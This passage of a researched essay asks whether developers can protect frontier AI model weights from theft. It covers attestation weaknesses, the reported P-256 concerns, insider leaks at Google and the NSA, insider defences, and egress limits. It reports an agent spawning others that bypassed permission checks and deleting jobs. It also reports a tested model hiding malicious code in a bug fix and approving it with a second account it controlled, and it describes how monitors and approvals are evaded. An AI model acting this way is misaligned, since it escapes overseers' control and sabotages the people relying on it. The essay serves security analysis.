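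AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a boot ROM flaw that it had disclosed in 2021. AMD can't rewrite a boot ROM, so it addressed that flaw by letting customers check the firmware version through attestation. An attacker who has a chip's seed can defeat this check by forging a report for any version, so AMD's reply is not very reassuring. A developer can still refuse all Milan chips, but can't refuse only those whose seeds have been stolen.

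### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Even a genuine, accurate report can mislead a verifier if it describes a different machine from the one the verifier is connected to. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led an analysis of attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. The team tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) explains that a client could check a legitimate server and then encrypt its data to a malicious one. The problem affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately and Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems.

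The temporary key in each report probably makes simple relaying less of a threat to a service that releases keys for model weights. But the service still has no evidence of where the attested machine is. According to *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026), a report identifies the processor model, the microcode and the software that started, but not the processor's location.

Google, for example, publishes the startup firmware for its confidential virtual machines. The Ritual engineer's essay argues that anyone could run this firmware on their own hardware and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre. Guards and cameras protect only the machines near them, so they don't protect the weights if a developer can't tell whether it is sending a key to a guarded building or a private laboratory.

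### Knowing which measurement to expect

Comparing a fingerprint with independently compiled source code is difficult on the large clouds, because part of the software belongs to the operator.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google signs the fingerprints of its startup firmware but doesn't publish the source code, so customers can confirm that they have the firmware Google intended but can't tell what it does. On Microsoft's Azure, the hardware measures a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system, and that layer measures everything else. Microsoft has published source code for this layer, but outsiders can't match the code to the program on a server. Amazon's Nitro has the simplest attestation reports, each signed by Amazon. Nitro lacks hardware memory encryption like Intel's or AMD's, and it openly requires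 customers to trust Amazon.

The essay concludes that customers of all three have to trust the operator, the party confidential computing is supposed to exclude. The measurement also leaves out some information. The host supplies configuration tables to each virtual machine when the machine starts, and researchers have used unmeasured tables to run their own code inside protected machines.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by renting whole servers and supplying all the software itself, but it must then keep its own list of good fingerprints and update the list with every release.

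### The signatures themselves

All these checks assume that nobody can forge a signature. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, jointly urged everyone to do the same.

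The next day, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. Certificate authorities are organisations that vouch for websites' identities. P-256 is an elliptic curve, the mathematical structure behind many digital signatures. The change takes effect on 15 March 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). It applies to the authorities' keys, though Google also encourages websites to replace their own.

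Nobody has published the underlying discovery. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes from the list of algorithms the NSA wants operators to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required larger keys. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 had been broken. Schneier did not know the details and cautioned that cryptographers call a system broken even if it is only weaker than designed. The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said there was "no immediate threat".

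The uncertainty matters most for Intel, whose specifications for SGX and TDX attestation use P-256 for the reports, the chip certificates and the root. AMD signs SEV-SNP reports with the larger curve P-384 and uses RSA, an older system based on a different mathematical problem, for the certificates above them. NVIDIA's GPUs also use P-384.

If someone could affordably calculate a P-256 private key from its public key, they could recover Intel's root key without accessing a server. They could then certify chips that don't exist, much as anyone with HDCP's master key could create valid devices. Revoking individual chips would not help, and the attacker could also forge Intel's revocation lists, which Intel signs with P-256 too. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, infers from Chrome's focus on certificate authorities that the attack is probably expensive, and argues that keys are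 more attractive targets when they last longer and sign for more things. An attestation root key lasts a long time and signs for many things.

The web can move away from P-256 quickly because browsers decide which authorities to trust, most certificates last 90 days, and every browser already accepts alternatives. An AI developer can decide which roots its key service trusts, but it can't make existing chips sign with a different algorithm. The manufacturer would have to supply new certificates and perhaps new signing software.

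A weak curve could also expose keys that a developer has already released. If the temporary key in a report uses such a curve, an operator who recorded the exchange could later work out the model's decryption key and decrypt a stored copy of the weights. Replacing the algorithm afterwards would not protect that copy.

### What the proposed repairs would fix

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it knows which key was stolen. The TEE.fail team had set up a public bot that produced forged reports, so Intel could identify the bot's key. Intel told verifiers to fetch a revocation list issued after 9 November 2025, about twelve days after the disclosure, and noted that a verifier using an older stored copy would still accept the bot's reports. A spy service would not expose its key by publishing a bot. The authority behind AACS could examine pirated films for clues to which player had been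 broken, but someone stealing weights may need to use a chip's key only once, leaving little to examine.

Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement to fix the location problem. When a cloud provider installs a server, the server generates an identifier. The provider signs a statement that the identifier belongs to its fleet, and the hardware includes the identifier in every report. This would stop a thief from using the key of a chip bought second-hand. If someone steals the key of an endorsed server, the provider can reset the server, which changes its identifier and invalidates the old endorsement.

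*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a more thorough method, Data Center Execution Assurance. It ties the CPU's report to a separate security chip, or a software version of one, that the provider has certified. When a customer rents a whole server, it also checks the hypervisor. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, who both work with the company that developed this method, think Intel's simpler method may be enough for an ordinary cloud contract. Neither method shows whether a server has since been moved. A dishonest operator could remove an endorsed server from the building and keep producing valid reports until the endorsement expired or somebody updated the inventory.

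A developer could instead keep its own list of approved CPUs, which Chuang and colleagues describe as more restrictive. The developer would then rely on the keys of only the few hundred or thousand chips it uses, rather than those of every chip the manufacturer has sold. The list is most useful if the developer's own staff inspect the servers and record the identifiers, since an operator that wanted the weights could otherwise submit the identifier of a machine it had already tampered with.

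Physical custody protects against interposers unless the people guarding the building are the attackers. The Ritual engineer's essay points out that an interposer attack at a large cloud company would involve several people, any of whom might reveal it. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks that trying to exclude the host entirely is a mistake and that the technology's real purpose is to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. Custody does little against Fabricked or Mior, which a single administrator might carry out remotely. Firmware updates can fix the flaws behind these two attacks if the verifier requires the new versions and the version numbers are genuine.

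Guards at a data centre can't protect the manufacturer's own keys either. The same essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep root key material for every CPU they ship, which a government could compel them to hand over. Developers can't check this from outside. They could require reports from two manufacturers' chips before releasing a key, but this helps only if an attacker can't pair a genuine report from one machine with a forged report from another.

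Post-quantum signatures would protect the chain against a break of P-256 and, later, against quantum computers. ML-DSA, the leading replacement, has 3,309-byte signatures in one common version, compared with 64 bytes for P-256, so chips and verifiers need more memory and new software. Valsorda recommends P-384 or RSA only as a stopgap where ML-DSA is not yet available. None of these algorithms would have prevented WireTap or TEE.fail, because a thief who extracts a chip's key can sign with it.

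## Whether developers can keep insiders and states from their own copies

Copy protection is a weak guide to thefts from a developer's own servers, because the thief does not already have the machine that holds the weights. Companies and intelligence agencies that kept secret files on their own networks are better precedents, and several of them lost files they had strong reasons to protect.

### How well developers guard their weights now

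On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not states. The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

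Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair because a company has good reasons not to disclose all its defences. But outsiders can't see all of a company's weaknesses either, so the true level could be higher or lower than RAND assessed. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about frontier companies in general, also puts their security at roughly SL3.

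Anthropic's own documents are better evidence than anonymous sources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to the article, the risk report describes sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for Anthropic's current safeguards, along with state hackers who combine several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers and that it was investing heavily to be able to.

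Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, lists similar exclusions. The company's stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote that defending against such insiders and states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

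The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading, because an engineer needs no special skill to qualify. Anthropic defines it as an insider who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an employee with significant access, so by its own account Anthropic does not claim to meet all of SL3, regardless of what RAND could or couldn't see. Although sophisticated insiders are out of scope, several of the ten controls listed in the February report would make theft by an insider harder.

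The August report also gives reasons to expect the problem to get worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, summarises them. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. AI models are improving faster than defences are. Anthropic is also making it harder to misuse or imitate its models through the normal service, by checking customers more strictly and hiding parts of the output that would help someone train a copy. As those routes become harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

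The report also disclosed Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. It is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole Model 2, and objects that Anthropic still protects its weights only to the ASL-3 standard. Keeping a model in-house means fewer people can use it, but anyone who can reach the servers may still be able to steal it.

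### What the developers have promised

Most leading developers have published a policy that ties security to what their models can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, found that each policy commits the developer to protecting models with more worrying capabilities against more sophisticated thieves. Some of these commitments are firmer than others.

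Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. On its own, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, keep much fuller records of its AI development, and pay for "moonshot" research into defences against the best-resourced attackers.

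The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly recommends that the whole field adopt SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can automate it. Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to limit access to its most dangerous models to a few experts, and to prevent theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a commercial limit that would not constrain a state's spies.

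These promises share a gap. A developer usually learns what a model can do by testing it partway through training or later, when the weights already exist. If the tests show that the model needs SL4, the developer can delay its release, but a thief could steal the weights before the developer can build a new data centre or vet its staff.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft by an insider at an AI company. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to fifteen years in prison, and each trade-secret count up to ten.

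According to the US Justice Department, Ding copied more than 2,000 confidential pages between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal account. In the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This information would help someone build a data centre for training models, but the charges did not involve any model's weights.

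He pasted material from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them, which let him avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work. In December 2023, Google noticed some later uploads and questioned him. He assured an investigator that he had kept nothing. Google searched its older records only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. By then the main thefts were between seven and nineteen months old.

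The case shows that a wealthy company with a large security team can miss a theft recorded in its own logs, as Google did for months. But nobody could paste terabytes of weights into a notes program, so the case doesn't show that an engineer could have taken a model the same way.

### Agencies that lost their own secrets

Intelligence agencies vet their staff far more thoroughly than companies do and can threaten them with long prison sentences, yet they still lost some of their most sensitive files. Microsoft also lost a signing key, but to a state's hackers rather than employees.

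| Owner | Who took the material | What got out | How the owner found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding, an engineer | More than 2,000 pages on chips and data centres | New uploads, then a search of old records |
| NSA, 2013 | Edward Snowden, a contractor | Perhaps 1.5 million documents | He went missing, and newspapers published some |
| NSA, by 2016 | Unknown | Tools for breaking into computers | A group called the Shadow Brokers posted them |
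| CIA, 2016 | Joshua Schulte, a programmer | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes | WikiLeaks published some as "Vault 7" in 2017 |
| Microsoft, by 2023 | Hackers linked to China | A key for signing login tokens | A customer noticed intruders in its email |

Snowden had worked as a system administrator. System administrators maintain an organisation's computers, so they can open files they don't need to read for their work. Officials later told the New York Times that he had used ordinary software to collect documents automatically, and that his office in Hawaii had not yet received the monitoring tools used at the agency's headquarters.

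The Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools in August 2016. Other people soon built one of them into WannaCry, which disabled hospitals and businesses around the world in May 2017. The public has never learned how the group got the tools. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group had used versions of some of them from March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the Chinese group might have copied them from an American attack. Victims may be able to capture a hacking tool because it has to run on their machines, but weights that stay on a server aren't exposed in this way.

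While investigating the Shadow Brokers, the authorities searched the home of Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, and seized about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. He had been taking material home for about twenty years. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, though prosecutors never showed that he had passed anything to the Shadow Brokers or anyone else. His case suggests that the size of a weight file is not enough to protect it, since one employee with enough time can carry terabytes out of a secure building.

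In its internal review of the Vault 7 leak, the CIA blamed its own security practices. Staff who built hacking tools had shared administrator passwords, the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and it had not separated most of the tools from one another. The unit had put building tools ahead of protecting them. A developer racing to train its next model could easily have the same priorities.

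These agencies are an imperfect comparison for a developer. Many people needed the agencies' documents and tools for daily work, so those secrets were harder to confine than a single file of weights should be. But the agencies also had legal powers and experience that no AI company has.

### Secrets that held, and thefts nobody notices

Some organizations have kept secrets for decades. Around 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain read German messages during the Second World War, and the public did not learn the full story until 1974. British government mathematicians invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and their employer kept it secret until 1997. The private key Microsoft used to sign software for the original Xbox has never appeared in public. Hackers badly wanted it but had to attack the console instead.

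The Xbox key is the strongest of these examples, because anyone who published it would have become famous immediately. It was also small enough to keep in a hardware security module (HSM), whereas a frontier model is too large. The British cases are less encouraging. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war, so a foreign state learned the secret even though the public did not. Academics in the United States reinvented public-key cryptography within a few years of its secret invention in Britain, much as rival companies now catch up with a leading model.

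The CIA's review concluded that if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, "we might still be unaware of the loss". In the Microsoft case, a US government review board found that the company did not know how or when the hackers had obtained its key. Companies also keep some breaches to themselves. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. The company told its staff that spring, but the public learned of it more than a year later from the New York Times, which reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

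The accounts of the Financial Times story mention no actual theft of weights. How reassuring that is depends on how often such thefts come to light. Suppose someone thought there was a 20 percent chance that a state already had a particular model, and that the public would have heard about such a theft with a probability of 30 percent. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15 percent

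which is not much of a change.

### Defences against insiders

The most direct defence is to give fewer people access to the weights, as RAND advised. But every large system needs administrators, and the NSA had trouble reducing its reliance on them. After Snowden's disclosures, its director said the agency would cut about 90 percent of its system administrators by automating their work. A 2016 Defense Department review found that the agency had not meaningfully reduced the number of people with special privileges, and that staff sometimes left server racks unlocked.

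Another defence is to require two people for anything sensitive. Anthropic already makes a second employee approve requests for access to weights. Suppose that each authorised person has a 0.1 percent chance of being willing to steal the weights, that these chances are independent, and that dishonest colleagues would always find each other.

| People with access | Chance of at least one thief | Chance of at least two |
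|---|---|---|
| 200 | About 18 percent | About 1.7 percent |
| 20 | About 2 percent | About 0.02 percent |

The two measures reinforce each other. Cutting the number of people tenfold makes it about nine times less likely that one of them is a thief and more than ninety times less likely that two are.

Real approvals are weaker than this, because the second person may be careless. Anthropic's February report describes a similar problem with the company's programming tool, which asks employees to approve certain commands before an AI agent runs them. The company found that these checks seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands people see are harmless. An engineer who approves a trusted colleague's hundredth request has the same reason not to look closely. A spy who has taken over two accounts also doesn't need a dishonest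 colleague, because one account can approve the other's requests.

Developers can also stop people from handling the raw weights at all. A researcher would submit a program for checking and get back only the results, as in the weight enclaves of the draft SL5 Standard. The developer has to limit how much the programs return, since a large enough output could contain the weights.

This measure probably slows research the most. People who study a model's internal numbers look at them, change something and look again. A researcher who makes 20 small changes a day and waits ten minutes for each approval spends more than three hours a day waiting. Approvals also take up colleagues' time. If 200 researchers each make two requests a day, and each request takes fifteen minutes to check properly, checking them would occupy about a dozen people full-time. A developer could save time by approving common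 tasks in advance, but an insider would then look for a way to misuse those tasks. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen also thinks isolating systems and restricting staff could slow the development of models.

Vetting is meant to keep spies from being hired. In a filing before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that people had sought jobs there "under false identities" and that it expected more to try. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where the company's most advanced AI team works.

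Background checks are less effective against people who change their minds or come under pressure after they join. Snowden, Martin and Schulte all had security clearances. Strict vetting would also exclude some good researchers, many of whom come from abroad and have relatives whom a foreign government could threaten.

Monitoring is meant to catch the people vetting misses. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It also wants to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". Google's experience with Ding suggests that searching the logs matters as much as keeping them.

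*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee, whose use of AI the company did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started others that skipped the normal permission checks. Anthropic discovered them when one deleted a large number of jobs. The company thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It has since blocked this way around the permission checks, but its automated monitoring still does not cover every employee on its sensitive clusters.

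Anthropic recommends that controls across the industry restrict even a company's chief executive and its most privileged engineers once models can automate research. Hardly any ordinary defences do this, because managers can usually overrule the staff who run them.

### AI models as attackers

RAND wrote its scale in 2024 assuming that skilled people carry out the attacks, which is now out of date. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

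The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168 per attempt. RAND assumes a budget for one operation of up to $1,000 for an amateur (OC1) and up to $1 million for a crime syndicate (OC3). The $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts. An attacker's budget therefore indicates much less than it used to about what the attacker can do.

The test was easier than a real theft. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. A developer's security team could notice an intruder and shut it out.

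How much that chance is worth can be put in a simple model. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets caught with probability d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. If being caught ends the campaign, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / (p + d)

however cheap the attempts are. With p at 2 percent and no defenders, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get in. If defenders catch 20 percent of attempts, the chance falls to about 9 percent. But catching one attempt doesn't end a real campaign unless the defenders also work out how the attacker got in and close that route. If they only block an account, a state can start again the next day for another $168.

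Models can also imitate an insider. In July 2026, during another of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. The test gave it internet access and ran without its normal safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the model hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and then used a second account it controlled to approve the change. A two-person rule offers no protection if one attacker controls both accounts, so a developer has to check who is behind each account, for example by requiring a physical key or a meeting in person.

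Criminals don't need such advanced models to benefit. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) examines misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that AI finding new flaws is less of a danger than AI helping attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack.

The same abilities help defenders, who have some advantages. They can give a model the source code and a map of the network, run it for as long as they like, and fix the flaws it finds before anyone else sees them. Anthropic made this argument when it gave an earlier version of Mythos to a small group of organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) offered the newer model more widely for defensive work and announced a $35 million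 fund for securing open-source software, which AI developers use heavily.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that defensive measures take longer to spread than attacks do. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while a defender has to write a repair, test it and install it on every machine. AMD's repair for Skyfall was still on its way to some customers when the flaw became public. A developer has one advantage: it has its strongest model months before anyone else does and can spend that time attacking its own network with it, provided nobody steals the model first.

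AI may also help against insiders, whether human or AI, by reading far more logs than people can. In February 2026 Anthropic's monitor for its programming agents raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records. In tests, the monitor caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks, and all five attacks that researchers had written into records of real work. Nobody had adjusted those five to evade it, as a determined spy would. A METR staff member who spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

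## Whether delay, file size and short-lived value are enough

A secret only needs protection for as long as it is valuable. Films and games sell best when they are new, so copy protection that held for a few months may have paid for itself. Model weights also lose their value quickly, and their enormous file size is an advantage that keys and passwords lack.

### What a few weeks' delay is worth to a game

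The best evidence that delay pays comes from Denuvo, software that publishers add to PC games to stop people from removing the licence checks. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Volckmann estimated sales from player reviews and the number of people playing.

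TechSpot explains that the study relies on the randomness of when cracks appear. In any given week after release, hackers have cracked some games and not others, so the uncracked ones indicate what the cracked ones would have earned if they hadn't been cracked. This comparison could mislead if hackers went after the best sellers first. heise online's *Games* reports that more expensive or better-reviewed games were not cracked faster, which supports the assumption that the timing is random but doesn't rule out other differences, such as how much hackers wanted a particular game.

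Volckmann found that a crack reduced a game's weekly revenue by about 19 percent. The effect on total revenue depended on how soon after release the crack appeared. App2Top gives the estimated loss as 20 percent for a crack in the week of release, 5 percent for one after six weeks, and almost nothing for one after twelve.

These figures also show how fast a game's value runs out. If a crack removes 19 percent of all later revenue, and a crack after six weeks costs 5 percent of the total, then about 5/19, or 26 percent, of the revenue was still to come. Suppose that the remaining share falls exponentially, as in the Princeton model of Blu-ray protection. It is then

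e^(−t/L)

after t weeks, with L equal to about 4.5. After twelve weeks about 7 percent of the revenue remains, and a crack costs a little over 1 percent of the total, which fits the study's result.

Protection that reliably lasts twelve weeks would therefore save about 93 percent of the revenue that a crack on the first day would destroy. If twelve weeks is only the average, the saving is smaller, because some games are cracked within days. For cracks that arrive at random, the Princeton formula, C / (C + L), gives about 73 percent.

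Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo beyond about three months, according to The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds*. Removing it after that would cost them almost nothing and might please customers who dislike it.

Hackers were still defeating Denuvo in 2026. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported on 18 September that the company had sued someone known as voices38, whose patches directly target Denuvo's checks. Sobiraj's *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (2026) explained that Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, had asked a court to help it identify voices38. Ten days after VGC's report, another group, DenuvOwO, which used a hypervisor instead, announced that it was stopping. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following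 Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that a member had cited legal action as a concern. Pay-television companies also relied on the courts when their technology failed. For a publisher, though, the number of games cracked in their first few weeks matters more than the total.

### How quickly a model loses its value

A frontier model loses its commercial advantage more slowly than a game does, but still within months. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to six months, depending on the estimate. If the gap is six months and a thief needs two months to steal a new model and get it running, the thief is about four months ahead of people who wait for a free equivalent.

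The cost of building an equivalent model also falls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $78 million to train, the figure RAND cited for GPT-4, would cost about $28 million to match a year later and less than $10 million after two years. These estimates assume the trend continues and the price of computing power stays the same. They also leave out salaries and failed experiments.

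Delay therefore makes the defender's task easier. Someone who could rebuild a model for $10 million has little reason to spend $50 million stealing it, unless they lack the chips or the engineers. That exception matters because American export controls are meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. A state that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model may still have enough to run one, so a stolen file would stay valuable to it for longer.

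The games study is also only a loose guide to a developer's losses. Pirates reduce a publisher's revenue because some of them would otherwise have bought the game. A spy service that steals a model and keeps it secret takes hardly any customers from the developer. The developer loses its lead over one rival, and the public may be exposed to whatever the thief does with the model, but sales figures don't measure either harm.

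A model can remain dangerous after it loses its commercial value. If it can help someone make a biological weapon, it can give the same help five years later, when nobody would pay to use it. Stealing the model adds less to the danger once anyone can download another with the same ability, but the danger remains until people have better defences. For biological weapons, those might include vaccines and screening of DNA orders, which take years to develop.

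The ability to break into computers probably loses value faster. A model that finds flaws in this year's software becomes less useful as companies repair them, so a six-month delay is valuable mainly if defenders use the time to find and fix the same flaws. A stolen model would still be useful against the many organisations that keep running old software.

A model that can do AI research may even become more valuable to a thief over time. The thief could use it to develop a successor, whereas a cracked game doesn't help anyone write the next one. After six months, the thief might have a better model of its own, and would keep that advantage even once the stolen model was out of date. A developer would therefore want to protect such a model for much longer than the six months suggested by the lag of open models.

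### How long a terabyte takes to leave

If a model has P parameters and stores each as b bits, a connection that carries r bits a second can send the whole file in

t = P × b / r

seconds. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte (eight bits) each takes up one terabyte.

| Speed of the connection | One byte per parameter | Half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
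| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

The last column applies if the thief rounds the weights to save space, as someone had done with the leaked Mistral model, and accepts some loss of quality.

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time, so a large file takes longer to steal. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* announced "preliminary" limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights. The company described most of its other new controls as standard practice elsewhere, but called this one more experimental. If a large transfer triggers an alarm, Anthropic can block it. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights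 out before someone noticed.

Setting limits on outbound data helped Anthropic detect intruders even before the limits were low enough to stop a theft, because its engineers had to find out how data was leaving its systems. The company also saw the limits as preparation for moving its weights to networks with no outside connection, which it thought it might eventually have to do.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. That would be 1 percent of a one-terabyte model. Limiting outgoing data is difficult because paying customers need their answers, which leave through the same connection.

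Suppose a service produces a million tokens a second. An uncompressed token takes up to about 17 bits, so the service needs at least 17 megabits a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the terabyte in five and a half days. But text compresses far better than weights. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model adapted to the subject of each conversation to shrink chatbot text to about a tenth of its size without losing any information. That could lower the limit to 1.7 megabits a second and extend the theft to 54 days. Having the model restate its solutions to competition mathematics problems more concisely reduced them to about 3.5 percent of their size. If that worked for all answers, the theft would take about five months.

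In their most extreme method, a smaller model drafts an answer, asks the stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revises it. Only ten bits leave the protected system for each problem. On benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the smaller model then solved between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that it had failed on its own but the stronger model had solved.

Much of this gain came from the smaller model's extra reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 19 percent of these problems when it answered its own ten questions and 23 percent when the stronger model answered them. On 34 harder competition problems, it did slightly better answering its own questions. Ten bits therefore carry some of the stronger model's ability, but not enough to replace its full answers. The method is also untested on open-ended work such as writing or giving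 advice, which many customers pay for.

An egress limit works only if all outgoing data passes through it and an intruder cannot raise it. An engineer with the right permissions might be able to raise it. The limit must also apply to all of a developer's sites together. Each site holds the same file, so twenty sites with separate limits of 1 megabit a second could together release a terabyte in less than five days. Rinberg and colleagues add that other researchers are looking for ways to compress weights further.

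The developer also has to detect a slow leak and respond to it. Google discovered its main losses to Linwei Ding at least seven months after they happened. At 1 megabit a second, a thief with seven months could take more than two terabytes. For a model that serves the public, capping the total outgoing data doesn't solve this without monitoring, because even the compressed service would send out a terabyte of genuine answers every 54 days. The developer has to check that the outgoing data consists of answers.

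No network limit stops an employee from carrying the weights out of the building, as Harold Martin did with the NSA's files.

### Why a locked file gives up the advantage of size

Film studios could not rely on file size for protection because they gave every customer the large file. A Blu-ray disc holds tens of gigabytes of encrypted video, but a pirate needed only the 16-byte key that decrypted it. In January 2007, websites listed the keys to about fifty films, which would have come to roughly 800 bytes in total. Limits on network traffic could not have stopped the keys from leaking, because they were short enough to copy onto a sheet of paper.

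A developer that sends encrypted weights to its customers is in the same position as the studios. The customer already has the terabyte of encrypted weights, so a thief on the premises needs only the key, which is perhaps 32 bytes. Once the key service has released the key, the developer relies entirely on the hardware to protect it. The developer can't limit egress, because the customer runs the network, and it can't expect a large transfer to reveal the theft.

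Rented servers raise a similar problem, because a cloud operator can copy the encrypted file from its own storage and wait for the key to leak. A developer that relies on the file's size to make theft harder should therefore guard the encrypted file almost as carefully as the decrypted one, and keep as few copies of it as possible.

File size also gives no lasting protection after a theft. A terabyte is awkward to share, but film pirates already exchange large files, and any company with the hardware to run a frontier model can easily store the weights.

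### Copying the output

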